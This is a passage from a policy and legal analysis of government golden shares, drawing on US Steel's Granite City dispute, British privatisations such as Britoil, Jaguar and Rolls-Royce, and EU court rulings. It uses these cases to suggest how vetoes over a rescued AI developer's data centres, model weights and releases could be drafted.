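In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, US Steel told the roughly 800 workers that it would also end slab processing in November. It would keep paying them, and they would keep their jobs until at least 2027 because of the national security agreement. Lutnick then warned US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, that the administration would not allow the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to the plant "indefinitely".

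Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto or only threatened to. *Tools of Statecraft* counts the episode as a use of the veto, and Fortune (2025) reported that Trump used his power to halt the shutdown. The Journal reported that US Steel backed down after a warning. *Tools of Statecraft* cites a newspaper report and a television interview with Lutnick as evidence, not a written refusal.

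The charter required written consent to idle the plant, so Trump could block the plan by not signing anything. US Steel backed down, so no court had to decide whether the plan broke the charter. The company could have argued that a plant with a full workforce on the payroll was not closed, or that the stoppage was a "Temporary Idling", which the charter permits but does not define in Article VI.

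The charter probably helped the government by giving Lutnick's warning a legal basis. It is hard to know how much it helped, because US Steel also depends on Washington for tariffs on imported steel, and Nvidia's board later gave way to Trump even though the government held no veto over the company.

The veto kept operations running that the owner wanted to stop, but it could not make them profitable. Suppose a plant loses $10 million a month when it runs, and would lose $7 million a month if it stood idle with everyone on full pay. A veto on idling costs the owner $3 million a month, or $63 million over the 21 months between the reversal at Granite City and the end of that plant's protection. An owner might well accept that cost to avoid a fight with the president. It would still have no reason to modernise the plant, and it could plan to close it as soon as the veto lapsed.

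Nippon Steel's spending plans gave Granite City's workers some reason to worry. Recycling Today noted that the company had publicised investments at its Indiana and Pennsylvania plants without mentioning Granite City. The outlook improved in December 2025, when US Steel announced that it would restart one of the plant's blast furnaces, citing customer demand. The veto may have helped by keeping the plant running until demand picked up. If the furnace is profitable in June 2027, though, that will be mostly because of the steel market.

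### Investment and pay talks in 2026

In June 2026 US Steel said it would spend up to $2.5 billion on its Mon Valley plants near Pittsburgh, as part of the roughly $11 billion investment promised by 2028. A new rolling mill at the Edgar Thomson plant will replace an 87-year-old one at the nearby Irvin plant (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley*).

That project also shows that the charter's wording is unclear. The charter protects each "Production Location" until 2035. If the term means a whole plant, US Steel can shut the old mill without asking, provided the rest of Irvin keeps working. If it means a single production line, the company needs consent to retire a machine from the 1930s, even though the replacement is the kind of investment the government demanded. A veto meant to prevent decline can delay modernisation if the drafters define what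 it protects too narrowly.

The pay clause came under scrutiny in the summer, when US Steel began negotiating a new contract with the United Steelworkers union. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside, reported that the national security agreement complicated those talks. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share had put Trump in a difficult position. A president who can veto decisions on pay and plants cannot easily claim that a dispute over them does not involve him.

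The charter gave the workers limited help. It forbids cuts to "base salary" until June 2030, but it does not require raises or mention overtime, bonuses or health insurance. "Salary" may not even cover production workers on hourly wages. The union had to bargain for anything more. It reached a tentative agreement with the company on 19 November (Weiss, 2026, *USW says it’s reached a tentative contract agreement with U.S. Steel*). The USW said the deal commits US Steel to investing $4.5 billion in plants where the union represents the workers (Inside INdiana Business, 2026, *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract*).

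### Wording a reserved matter

An AI developer's managers will know their business far better than the officials who hold the veto, so the list should describe events that an outsider can observe. "Idle" is a poor description, as the Granite City dispute showed. A measured threshold, such as US Steel's price floor or output below half of capacity for 60 days, leaves less to argue about. The drafters should also define the protected site, building or machine in the public charter, so that future lenders and buyers can read the limits they are expected to respect.

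Each veto should have its own end date, or a stated reason for having none. Officials should then give those dates when they describe the share. Workers at Granite City who heard the share called "perpetual" had good reason to think it protected them beyond June 2027.

Consent should come from an office, such as the Secretary of the Treasury, and the charter should say who acts when the post is vacant. If the charter names an individual, the drafters must write a second rule for that person's successors. In US Steel's case, naming an individual immediately led to a conflict between the White House's position and the text.

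Article VI sets no deadline for a reply. The company can act only with written consent, so the government can block it for years by not answering. *Tools of Statecraft* sees the open-ended design as an advantage over the fixed rules that CFIUS normally imposes, because the company can always try to persuade the government that a particular closure makes sense. This is a fair point, especially in AI, where nobody can foresee which assets will matter in five years, but the company can't persuade a government that doesn't have to answer. Article VI also lists no grounds for refusing consent, so an official could hold up a harmless request to extract an unrelated favour. A deadline and a short list of permitted grounds would keep most of the flexibility and make such abuse harder.

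What silence should mean depends on whether the company can undo the decision. If officials overlook a request to switch off some machines, the company can switch them on again later. If they overlook a request to sell the machines, the assets are gone. A clause for a rescued developer's main data centre might read:

> Until 30 June 2032 the Company shall not sell the Northfield data centre, or run it below half of its computing capacity for more than 60 days in a row, without the written consent of the Secretary of the Treasury. The Secretary may refuse consent only to protect national security or the continuity of public services, and shall reply within 30 days of receiving a complete request. If the Secretary does not reply in time, the Company may reduce capacity but may not sell.

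The charter would have to define computing capacity and a complete request, and make an exception for fires and power cuts. A threshold like this would clearly have required consent for the Granite City plan, because the plant would have processed nothing while its staff stayed on the payroll.

The clause would not require the developer to replace ageing chips, so a half-used data centre full of obsolete machines would satisfy it. If the government wants the site kept up to date, it needs to separately require the developer to spend a minimum amount each year. It should also fix a sum that the developer must pay for any shortfall, because declaring a failure to invest void achieves nothing.

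## Setting the scope and end date, from British privatisations

British ministers had to choose the scope and end date of a golden share many times in the 1980s and 1990s, as they sold state companies to private investors. They mostly wanted a say over who could own a company, whereas the US Steel list mainly covers how the company runs its plants.

### Why ministers kept a share in companies they sold

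Ministers had two reasons for keeping a share, and each called for a different end date. Lord Young, the trade secretary, distinguished them in late 1987. Some companies had to stay under British control permanently for defence or strategic reasons. Others were newly privatised and needed temporary protection from takeover while they adjusted.

Norman Lamont, a Treasury minister, accepted the distinction in a letter about Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials, which he put in the temporary group. The letter is in the Treasury file that opens with Leahy (1987), *BP Sale*. Lamont said the government should presume that it would redeem the share (return it to the company for its face value) "sooner rather than later". But he agreed to keep it past the first redemption date, partly because stock markets were still fragile after that autumn's crash. Young replied that giving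 up a golden share would always be politically awkward, and that such shares could gradually gain protected status for no good reason. An expiry date in the articles avoids this problem because no minister has to make the unpopular decision to give up the share.

When the government sold its remaining shares in BP in 1987, it did not take a golden share. Lamont told Parliament this was because BP had always been in the private sector (Hansard, 1988). By that reasoning, a rescued AI developer would not have qualified either. The closest British matches are Rolls-Royce, which came into public ownership when it ran out of money, and Jaguar, which did so when its parent, the carmaker British Leyland, ran out of money.

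### The main types of right

| Right | Company | Terms | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on any one holder | Jaguar | 15% of the shares | 31 December 1990 |
| Cap on any one holder | Regional electricity companies | 15% of the votes | 31 March 1995 |
| Limit on foreign ownership | Rolls-Royce | Each foreign holder must stay below 15% of the votes | None |
| Consent to asset disposals | Rolls-Royce | Covers a material part of the group or of its nuclear submarine business | None |
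| Nationality of directors | Rolls-Royce | Restricts who may sit on the board | None |
| Extra votes | Britoil | Lets the government outvote everyone else once a bidder seeks or holds over half the shares | None, but redeemed in 1990 |

Most of these limits are ordinary clauses in a company's articles. With a golden share, changing them requires the minister's consent as well as the usual three-quarters vote.

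*Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission by the economics consultancy Oxera, divides such rights into direct and indirect restrictions on investment. Ownership caps are direct restrictions, and they can harm a company by protecting lazy managers from takeover. Vetoes over management decisions are indirect restrictions, and their effect depends on how well officials use them.

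### Britoil: a veto traded for promises

Britoil was a North Sea oil producer based in Glasgow. When the government prepared to sell it in 1982, Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the golden share would be a "most formidable deterrent" to unacceptable buyers. He said the government had no intention of redeeming the share.

In December 1987 BP bought 14.7% of Britoil and offered to buy more. A Treasury official set out five options for Lawson, by then chancellor, ranging from blocking every bid to giving up the golden share at once. In the note, which is in the Leahy file, the official wrote that Britoil had had five years to establish itself and that only a national interest could justify protecting it indefinitely. The official considered the argument for independent British oil producers "not overriding".

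The Treasury was firmer in public, saying on 18 December that it intended to stop any bidder from controlling Britoil's board. It repeated this on 23 December, hours after the takeover regulator had cleared BP's £2.27 billion bid, according to NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected*. BP kept buying shares. By 1 February it had a deal for the American oil company Arco's 24% holding, which would raise its stake to nearly 54%, according to Hansard (1988).

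The golden share allowed the government to outvote all other shareholders on any resolution, as Lawson told Parliament on 11 January (Hansard, 1988). But it did not include a 15% cap on shareholdings, which would have stopped BP from buying the shares. The government could therefore have ended up running an oil company against the wishes of the firm that owned most of it.

It made a bargain instead, which Lawson announced on 23 February, when BP owned about 80% of Britoil. According to Hansard (1988), BP promised to

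- seek at least 5% more recoverable oil from Britoil's fields
- raise the two companies' exploration spending to between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990, from about £200 million
- run its combined British exploration and production business from Glasgow
- keep total employment in Glasgow and Aberdeen from falling as a result of the takeover.

In return, the government would not use its powers as long as BP kept its word. The government held on to the share to enforce the agreement, since it could still dismiss Britoil's whole board.

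Lawson argued in his defence that the share existed to keep out unacceptable owners, and that BP was acceptable. This only partly matched what he had said in 1982, when he spoke of "unacceptable" changes of control but also listed Britoil's independence among the things to protect and said that a buyer's nationality would not matter. John Smith, for the Labour opposition, called the bargain a "pathetic exercise in window dressing". The Treasury papers suggest a simpler explanation than weakness under pressure: even before BP had a majority, officials doubted that Britoil's independence was worth defending.

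The government redeemed the share in July 1990. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, said that estimated reserves had risen by 24.5% and that BP's net employment in Scotland had grown by about 500 (Hansard, 1990). Labour replied that the cross-party Energy Select Committee had advised keeping the share for the time being and was not convinced that BP had honoured the spirit of its promises on jobs. The 87 wells BP planned for 1990 also included some that other companies would drill on acreage it had sold. BP's promises ran only to 1990, after which the government had no special hold over its drilling.

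BP's promise about Glasgow might not have survived a legal challenge. In December a government lawyer had warned that making a Scottish headquarters a condition of any bid would be vulnerable under European law, because an English company could meet it more easily than a German one. Shareholders might also have sued over unfair treatment. BP made the promise as its own undertaking, which may have reduced the risk. A short list of permitted grounds for refusal would protect an AI developer from irrelevant demands, but it would also have ruled out much of what the government won at Britoil.

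### Jaguar: a veto with fourteen months left

The government sold Jaguar in August 1984 with a 15% cap on any one shareholding. The cap was meant to protect the carmaker from unwelcome bids "in its formative years" (Hansard, 1986). Five years after the sale, Ford and General Motors were building stakes in the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*.

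On 31 October 1989 the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that he would consent to lifting the cap if three-quarters of the votes cast by shareholders supported it. According to Hansard (1989), his reasons were that Jaguar was widely thought to need a stronger partner and that speculation about how he might use the share was distorting everyone's decisions. Labour's Bryan Gould asked why he had not first negotiated assurances from the bidders. Ridley answered that such decisions belonged to Jaguar's board, and that the share would expire at the end of 1990 anyway. The share had never given the government control over plants, research or new models.

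Within days, Ford agreed to buy all of Jaguar for nearly $2.38 billion. Prokesch (1989) reported in *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* that Jaguar's chairman had preferred a deal with General Motors that stopped short of a takeover.

The government got promises from Britoil's bidder but none from Jaguar's. Ridley's dislike of intervention explains part of the difference, but the end date mattered too. When a veto is about to expire, a bidder can wait it out, and if waiting a year would cost $100 million, it will not offer concessions worth more than that. The veto over closing US Steel's Granite City plant will lose bargaining power for the same reason as its June 2027 expiry approaches.

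An AI developer's golden share could avoid this if its end date depended on an event. For example, the cap could last until two years after the developer repaid its public support, with an extension for any bid already under way. The drafters would have to define repayment carefully, or the developer could choose when its protection ended.

### What the electricity takeovers can prove

The regional electricity companies of England and Wales are the best evidence that an ownership cap can stop takeovers. The government redeemed its golden shares in all twelve on 31 March 1995, which ended the 15% caps. Oxera found that within two years all but one had merged or had a new owner, usually a foreign one. The first bid for a water and sewerage company came two months after the golden shares in that industry ended.

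Buyers paid well above the previous market price, so the caps had been denying shareholders a possible gain. Suppose a share is worth £10 without a bid, and investors see a one-in-four chance of a bid at £14. They will pay about £11 for it. A cap that rules out the bid lowers the price by £1, or 9%. A rescued AI developer with such a cap would have to issue more shares to raise the same private money.

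The rush of bids does not prove that the caps made the companies worse run. Share prices also rose at companies that had not yet received bids, which suggests that investors expected takeovers to bring savings or other benefits. Oxera did not establish whether takeovers brought those benefits, and did not study the wider social costs and benefits of golden shares in any detail. All twelve electricity companies lost their protection on the same day, so there was no similar group that kept it to compare them with.

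Oxera also compared six other European companies in which governments held, or had recently held, special rights with similar firms elsewhere. Some did worse than their peers, and others did better on at least some measures. Oxera found no general rise in share prices when governments or courts moved to abolish the rights, perhaps because investors had expected the change. An earlier study of a large international sample found that golden shares reduced long-run share performance. Oxera's client, the European Commission, was challenging many of these rights in court, but Oxera reported its weaker results openly.

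None of this gives a price for a veto over the sale of model weights, which could still leave shareholders free to sell the whole company. The electricity companies still had a regulator after their caps expired. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a 2026 briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, cites Benjamin Werner's finding that governments gave up golden shares more readily where regulation or investment screening already protected the same interest. An end date for an AI developer's golden share is therefore easier to defend if another body will have power over the same risk by then.

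### Rolls-Royce from collapse to sale

Rolls-Royce went into receivership, a form of insolvency, on 4 February 1971. It had promised the American planemaker Lockheed a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price, and developing it had used up the company's cash. Edward Heath's Conservative government bought the aero-engine business and put it into a new state-owned company, partly to protect military engines and airlines that depended on the firm. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the company to private investors in May 1987 for about £1.36 billion and kept one special share.

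The government created the golden share when it sold the company in 1987, after the company had recovered. It had needed no veto while it owned the whole company, and as sole owner it could write one into the articles before any private investor bought in. A government that took 20% of an AI developer could not add a veto later unless the other shareholders agreed.

### What the Rolls-Royce share does now

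Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* describes a £1 share, held by the business secretary, that pays no dividend. The government can have it redeemed for £1 at any time. Its holder may attend and speak at shareholders' meetings but not vote, according to the *2026 Notice of AGM* (2026). The annual report summarises the company's current articles, adopted in May 2024, and its summary agrees on the main rights with the fuller wording of an earlier version (Rolls-Royce, 2022).

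No foreign holder may reach 15% of the votes in Rolls-Royce. If one does, the 2022 wording requires the board to order it to sell down within 21 days. The holder cannot vote the affected shares in the meantime, and if it fails to sell them, the board must try to do so itself. The government does not have to go to court or even notice the breach. The largest holdings investors had reported at the end of 2025 were BlackRock's 5.65% and Capital Group's 5.07%, both well below the limit. The limit does not apply to British buyers, so a British company could bid for all of Rolls-Royce without consent under this clause.

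The company also needs written consent to sell all or a material part of its overall business or of its nuclear business, which makes propulsion units for submarines. Under the 2022 articles, connected sales count together, so Rolls-Royce cannot avoid the veto by selling in small pieces. Issuing new shares in a subsidiary also counts as a sale if it makes Rolls-Royce lose control of a material business. Otherwise, the company could hand over a business without formally selling anything.

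A sale is material if it reaches 25% on one of several measures. One measure compares the sale price with the group's net assets, meaning its assets minus its liabilities in the accounts. The veto can therefore cover sales worth far less than 25% of the company's market value. Rolls-Royce had net assets of about £2.75 billion at the end of 2025, so a sale for about £690 million would count as material. That is less than 1% of the company's market value, which was about £79 billion at the average price it paid for its own shares that year.

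A year earlier the group's net assets had been minus £881 million. A quarter of that is also negative, so under a literal reading any sale would have met the test. The articles let the auditors adjust the figures, which presumably prevents absurd results. A newly rescued AI developer could easily have negative net assets too, so its articles should use a fixed sum or name the protected assets.

Under the 2022 articles, the effect of government silence also depends on the risk. If Rolls-Royce wants to change a definition in its articles, it may do so unless the government objects within 20 business days. A disposal has no such deadline and cannot proceed without written consent.

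### Why this share has lasted

Rolls-Royce's golden share has survived partly because ministers loosened it. The original articles capped total foreign ownership. Ministers raised the caps for Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace in August 1989, after reaching agreement with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989). Today's limit applies to each foreign holder separately, so foreign investors could together own most of the company. The 2022 articles also allow the board and the government to relax several of the protected clauses without a shareholders' vote. The government could therefore drop a restriction that had become a nuisance and keep the rest.

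The listed parent is now a different legal entity from the one the government sold in 1987, but its articles also contain the special share. Drafters of an AI developer's terms should require any new parent company to issue an equivalent share, because a veto in a subsidiary's charter does not by itself bind the parent.

Hansard (1989) lists six golden shares that the trade secretary held that December, in British Telecom, Cable and Wireless, British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce, British Steel and Jaguar. Only those in the two defence companies, Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace (now part of BAE Systems), remain. The most likely reason is that Britain still needs submarine reactors and does not want a foreign owner to control their supply, whereas Jaguar needed protection only while it settled. A past rescue cannot explain the difference, since Jaguar had also been rescued. The lack of an end date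 cannot explain it alone, because Britoil's golden share had no end date and lasted less than eight years.

Neglect may also have helped golden shares survive. In 1999 The Independent reported that the Treasury had at first struggled to remember how many it still owned, which was fourteen. In 2003 the EU's top court ruled against one of the fourteen, in the airport operator BAA. A share with no end date can outlive the reason for it because nobody reviews it, so an open-ended veto over an AI developer should have fixed review dates, perhaps every five years, on which the minister must publish reasons for keeping it or let it lapse.

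## Passing the tests of the EU Court of Justice

An EU government that rescued an AI developer could not simply copy the British special shares. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and between them and other countries. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital. The European Court of Justice has applied this ban to golden shares since 2000, and governments have nearly always lost.

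An ordinary equity stake rarely causes legal problems, because the Court mainly objects to powers that ordinary company law would not give to a shareholder with a stake of the same size.

### Five questions about a special right

The Court has no official checklist, but its reasoning amounts to five questions:

1. Does the right deter investors from other member states? A right that might put people off buying shares counts as a restriction, even if it treats domestic and foreign buyers alike.
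2. Does it serve an accepted public interest, such as public security or the supply of an essential service?
3. Are the criteria for using it precise, and can investors know them in advance?
4. Can a court review each use?
5. Is it proportionate, meaning suited to its aim and no more restrictive than the aim requires?

A right is lawful if it deters no investors, but otherwise it has to pass all four remaining tests. The Court usually treats precise criteria and court review as parts of proportionality, but a drafter should check them separately because the Court has ruled against many golden shares for having vague criteria.

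The European Court of Justice readily rejects open discrimination. Portugal limited how many shares nationals of other member states could buy in certain privatised companies, and in June 2002 the Court found this obviously unlawful. Portugal also defended its approval rights as a way to safeguard the state's financial interests, but the Court held that such economic grounds can never justify a restriction. So a government that has put €20 billion into a developer cannot defend a veto by saying that it wants to protect the money. It would have to protect the money as a bank would, by taking security over assets and attaching conditions to its loans.

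Spain's defeat in May 2003 helps show which companies qualify for protection. Spain required official approval for mergers, break-ups and other major decisions at five privatised companies. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), a crisis could justify measures to protect supplies of oil, electricity and telephone services. The Court did not accept this defence for a tobacco company or an ordinary commercial bank, because neither existed to provide a public service. An AI developer resembles the telephone company if hospitals and tax offices run on its models, but size alone will not qualify one that mostly sells writing assistants to consumers.

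Spain also lost its case over the oil, electricity and telephone companies, because officials had almost unlimited discretion. Companies could apparently challenge a refusal in court, but the law gave judges no precise criteria for reviewing it. An end date makes a veto easier for a company to tolerate, but the Court said that limiting the rules to ten years did not cure the infringement.

Four other cases show how the questions work in practice.

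| Question | Belgium, gas (2002) | France, oil (2002) | Britain, airports (2003) | Germany, cars (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters investors? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted public interest? | Yes | Yes | Britain claimed none | Possible in principle |
| Precise criteria? | Yes | No | Not examined | Not the deciding issue |
| Court review? | Yes | Not the deciding issue | Not examined | Not the deciding issue |
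| Proportionate? | Yes | No | Not examined | No |

### The Belgian shares that survived

Belgium held one golden share in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and another in the gas distributor Distrigaz. The Court upheld both in a single judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002). The two shares had nearly identical terms:

- The energy minister could oppose a sale of certain assets, their use as security for a loan or a change in their purpose. At SNTC these were the main domestic pipelines. At Distrigaz they included gas storage, unloading and cross-border facilities.
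- The company had to notify the minister in advance, and the minister then had 21 days to object.
- Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. They had four working days to ask the minister to annul a decision that conflicted with national energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.
- The minister had to give formal reasons, and the company could challenge them before the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court.

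The companies had to give advance notice but did not need approval. The Belgian government said that giving notice of an asset sale did not suspend the sale. If the minister did nothing for 21 days, the sale stood. The Court favored this arrangement because it left decisions to the company and made the government take the initiative. It also noted that the powers covered only strategic assets and related management decisions, and that the minister could intervene only when energy policy was at risk.

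The Belgian wording was imprecise, since the minister could object to anything he considered harmful to "the national interest in the energy sector". The short deadlines, the limited range of assets covered and the duty to give reasons seem to have made up for this. The Court relied partly on Belgium's own statements, which the European Commission did not contradict, to find that the minister had to give reasons and that courts could review his decisions. A government drafting new terms should write both safeguards into the document.

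Belgium also benefited from the burden of proof. The Commission, which had brought the case, suggested that long-term supply contracts, licences or detailed technical standards would achieve the same aim with less interference. The Court was not convinced that contracts or licences would allow a fast enough response in a crisis, and thought that detailed standards could restrict companies more than an occasional veto would.

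### Elf Aquitaine and the missing criteria

France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine was similarly meant to keep fuel flowing in a crisis. A 1993 decree required the economy minister's approval before anyone could hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the shares or votes. It also let the government oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including Elf's companies in Gabon and Congo.

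In *Commission v France* (2002), delivered on the same day as the Belgian ruling, the European Court of Justice accepted the aim but rejected both powers. The decree mentioned only the protection of "the national interest", so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse. In 1999 France had offered to require approval only for holdings that might disrupt its petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate, and the decree before the Court still had no such condition.

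The power over the subsidiaries is closer to Belgium's, because it named the assets and let the government object to a sale instead of requiring approval beforehand. The Court still rejected it because nothing limited the minister's reasons for objecting. The veto clauses in US Steel's charter list no grounds for refusing consent, so they would also fail if an EU government held them.

In 2009 the Court ruled against Italy, even though its decree listed the dangers that could justify using its special powers, because the descriptions were too general. The terms of a golden share in an AI developer would need to be more specific than "national security". They could say, for example, that the minister may object if a sale would leave a named emergency service without a working model.

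### Why ordinary company articles did not save BAA

Britain's share in BAA gave the government a veto over winding up the company or selling an airport, and the company's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the voting shares. Britain argued that these were the company's private rules, like those any group of shareholders might adopt, and that they did not affect investors' access to the market. It expressly declined to argue that a public interest justified them, so when the Court rejected the company law argument on 13 May 2003, the Court had no other defence to examine.

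The Court treated the government as a public authority, not as an ordinary shareholder, because a minister had approved BAA's articles under the Airports Act 1986, the statute that privatised the airports. It took a similar view in 2006 of Dutch special shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG, which were also based on company articles. Britain changed the rules for BAA in July 2004, and the Commission closed the case that October, according to European Sources Online.

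BAA's lawyers could at least have argued that airports are essential infrastructure. A government that takes a golden share in an AI developer should state the public interest in the company's articles of association and defend it from the start, even if it also believes the share is a purely private arrangement.

These cases leave open whether a government that took a golden share in a rescue could defend it by saying that it had bargained like any other investor. BAA, Elf and the Belgian gas companies had all belonged to the state, which kept special powers when it sold them. A failing AI developer would already be private, and a private lender might also demand a veto over asset sales. The government's argument would be better than Britain's, but risky to rely on. It would look weak if only a minister could hold the share, if the share's stated purpose was public security, or if parliament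 had to pass a special law for the rescue.

Academic lawyers have criticised the Court for failing to explain clearly what counts as a restriction. Gerner-Beuerle (2012), in *Shareholders between the market and the State*, writes that no coherent test has emerged. Antonaki, in *Keck in Capital*, proposes a narrower test that would treat a measure as a restriction only if it departs from ordinary company law and hinders foreign investors' access to the market. This would give governments more freedom over company law in general, but it probably would not protect a ministerial veto over a developer, which departs from ordinary company law by design.

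### Volkswagen's two rulings

Germany's special rights over Volkswagen came from a 1960 law rather than a special share. The law capped any shareholder's votes at 20% of the total. It also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions that normally need 75% under German law, so a holder of 20% could block them. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they owned shares.

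In 2007 the Court found against all three rules. It objected to the combination of the cap and the high majority, which let Lower Saxony block major decisions with about 20% of the votes while no other shareholder could build up a larger vote, however much it invested. Germany said the rules protected workers and small shareholders. The Court accepted that such aims can be legitimate, but Germany could not explain why they required this much public influence.

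Germany then abolished the cap and the reserved board seats but kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again and asked for fines. It lost in October 2013, when the Court held that the 2007 judgment had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. The Court decided only that Germany had complied with that judgment, and it has never ruled that the 80% rule is lawful on its own. ECGI describes Germany's attempts to preserve the blocking minority as disproportionate, but Lower Saxony still has it.

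A government with 20% of a rescued developer could ask for a similar rule that any shareholder with enough votes could use. This would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a minister's veto, though it could still fail. But the state would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions once new share issues diluted its stake below 20%, and the rule would not cover model releases unless the company's articles required a shareholder vote on them.

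### How often governments have won

ECGI counts 18 golden share rulings between 2000 and 2013, in which only two arrangements survived the proportionality test. Antonaki (2019), in *Privatisations and golden shares*, finds that only the Belgian judgment upheld special rights. *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen* (2014) counts 15 cases and also finds only one success.

The figures agree if ECGI's two surviving arrangements are the SNTC and Distrigaz shares, which the Court upheld together. ECGI does not name the two, so one could instead be Volkswagen's 80% rule. That fits less well, because the Court did not apply the proportionality test in 2013 and ECGI counts Germany among the governments that lost. Either way, Belgium is the only government that has persuaded the Court that a golden share was justified.

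The record may make the test look slightly harsher than it is. The Commission chose which golden shares to take to court, and presumably left some of the more defensible ones alone. Governments also kept losing because they had not written down when they would use their powers, which a drafter can fix.

A veto that breaks EU law can still bind a company for years. The Commission first wrote to France about Elf in May 1998, and the judgment came just over four years later. But investors don't have to wait for the Commission. They can rely on the free movement of capital in national courts, as small shareholders and a consumer group did in Italy when they challenged the city of Milan's special rights over an energy company. Such a case is unlikely while a developer is close to bankruptcy. Once it had recovered, its shareholders or a blocked bidder would have the money and the motive to bring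 one, so a poorly drafted veto is most likely to fail when the government needs it.

### When investment screening can replace a golden share

In *National responses to the European Court of Justice case law* (Werner, 2017), Benjamin Werner found that governments gave up golden shares more readily when they had a fallback, and he argues that having one mattered more than political pressure to comply. A government that says it needs a golden share for security may be willing to trade it for a general law that does the same job.

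Foreign investment screening is the most obvious fallback, and the EU has just strengthened it. Regulation 2026/1386 took effect on 16 July 2026 and replaced the 2019 rules, with an 18-month transition, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*. The transition therefore ends in January 2028.

The old rules helped governments share information but did not require them to screen investments. All 27 member states must now have a screening system. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* that they had all set one up by the time the regulation took effect, and that Cyprus was the last to do so, in April. The systems must cover a minimum list of sectors that includes semiconductors, quantum technology and certain uses of AI, and governments may add others. The national government still makes the final decision on each investment. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, stratejik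 sektörlerdeki yabancı yatırımları sıkı denetimden geçirecek* (2026) reports that the rules also cover investments that foreigners make through their subsidiaries in the EU.

For a developer based in the EU, foreign investment screening serves much the same purpose as the ownership caps in British special shares. It lets a government block a worrying foreign buyer without holding any share in the company, and it does not expire when the rescue ends. But it applies only when somebody invests, so it would not ordinarily stop the developer's existing owners from copying the weights to their own servers abroad, and it gives the government no say over a model release. The minimum rules also exclude most new-build projects, such as a foreign company building its own data centre, although governments may choose to screen those.

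Gao quotes an adviser at the law firm Freshfields who warns investors that in some countries even a small stake can trigger a compulsory screening filing if it comes with a board seat or a veto over particular matters. A non-EU government might therefore need another government's permission to take a golden share in a European developer.

Screening decisions face limits similar to those on golden shares. In 2023 the Court ruled against Hungary, which had stopped a Hungarian company with a Bermudian parent from buying a local gravel producer. Hungary said it was protecting supplies for the building industry, but the Court did not consider the risk to those supplies a serious enough threat to society. A government would have a much stronger security argument for advanced AI than for gravel, but it would still have to connect the danger to the particular buyer.

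### Trying the test on two AI vetoes

Suppose Finland rescues a developer whose models run the country's emergency call centres. The government wants to keep the models' weights and the data centre that runs them in Finland. It proposes a right modelled on Belgium's, under which the developer must give notice before moving either abroad. The minister can object within 21 days, with reasons, if the move would endanger the call centres or expose the weights to theft. The government also considers a simpler clause, under which the developer may not release any model without the minister's consent.

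No court appears to have ruled on a golden share in an AI developer, so these answers are predictions from the older cases.

| Question | Moving the data centre | Moving the weights | Releasing any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters investors? | Yes, so it needs a justification | Yes, so it needs a justification | Yes, so it needs a justification |
| Accepted public interest? | Pass | Pass | Fail, because the clause states no aim |
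| Precise criteria? | Pass | Pass if the articles define the theft risk | Fail |
| Court review? | Pass | Pass | Fail, because a judge has nothing to measure a refusal against |
| Proportionate? | Probably pass | Doubtful for moves within the EU, more likely to pass for moves outside it | Fail |

The data centre is the easier case because it resembles a pipeline. If the machines left Finland, the government could not protect or take over the service in a crisis. The Commission might reply that a data centre in Sweden would work as well, or that a service contract with heavy penalties would restrict the company less. Finland would need evidence that the machines must be on its soil for it to act quickly in an emergency.

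Weights are different because a developer can copy them. If it sends a copy to Ireland and keeps the original running in Finland, the call centres are unaffected. To keep them working, Finland needs only a guarantee that a usable copy and enough computers to run it will stay in the country. A ban on sending copies abroad makes sense only as protection against theft or hostile governments. Even then, it is hard to see why a secure site in Ireland should need the minister's permission when an insecure one in Finland would not. The EU also bars national rules that require data to stay in one member state, except on grounds of public security. Finland would do better to limit the veto to moves outside the EU or to sites that fall below a published security standard.

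The Belgian timetable would also need changing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the developer could send abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If notice did not suspend the transfer, as with Belgium's asset sales, the minister would still have almost 21 days to object to a completed transfer, and no court order could reliably bring back every copy. The drafters should require the company to wait before transferring the model. The Belgian rules on board decisions offer some support for this, since a request to annul a decision suspended it for up to eight working days, but the Court has not approved a 21-day standstill, and a shorter one would be easier to defend.

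The release veto has the same flaw as France's golden share in Elf. It applies equally to a small translation model and to a model that could help someone build a weapon, and the developer cannot predict whether either will be approved. It also requires prior approval, which the Court allows only where a later check would not be enough.

Finland would have a good reply to that last point for some releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, so a later objection is useless. It can, however, switch off a paid service. The government could therefore justify prior approval for publishing the weights of models with stated dangerous capabilities, but would struggle to justify it for every update to a chatbot.

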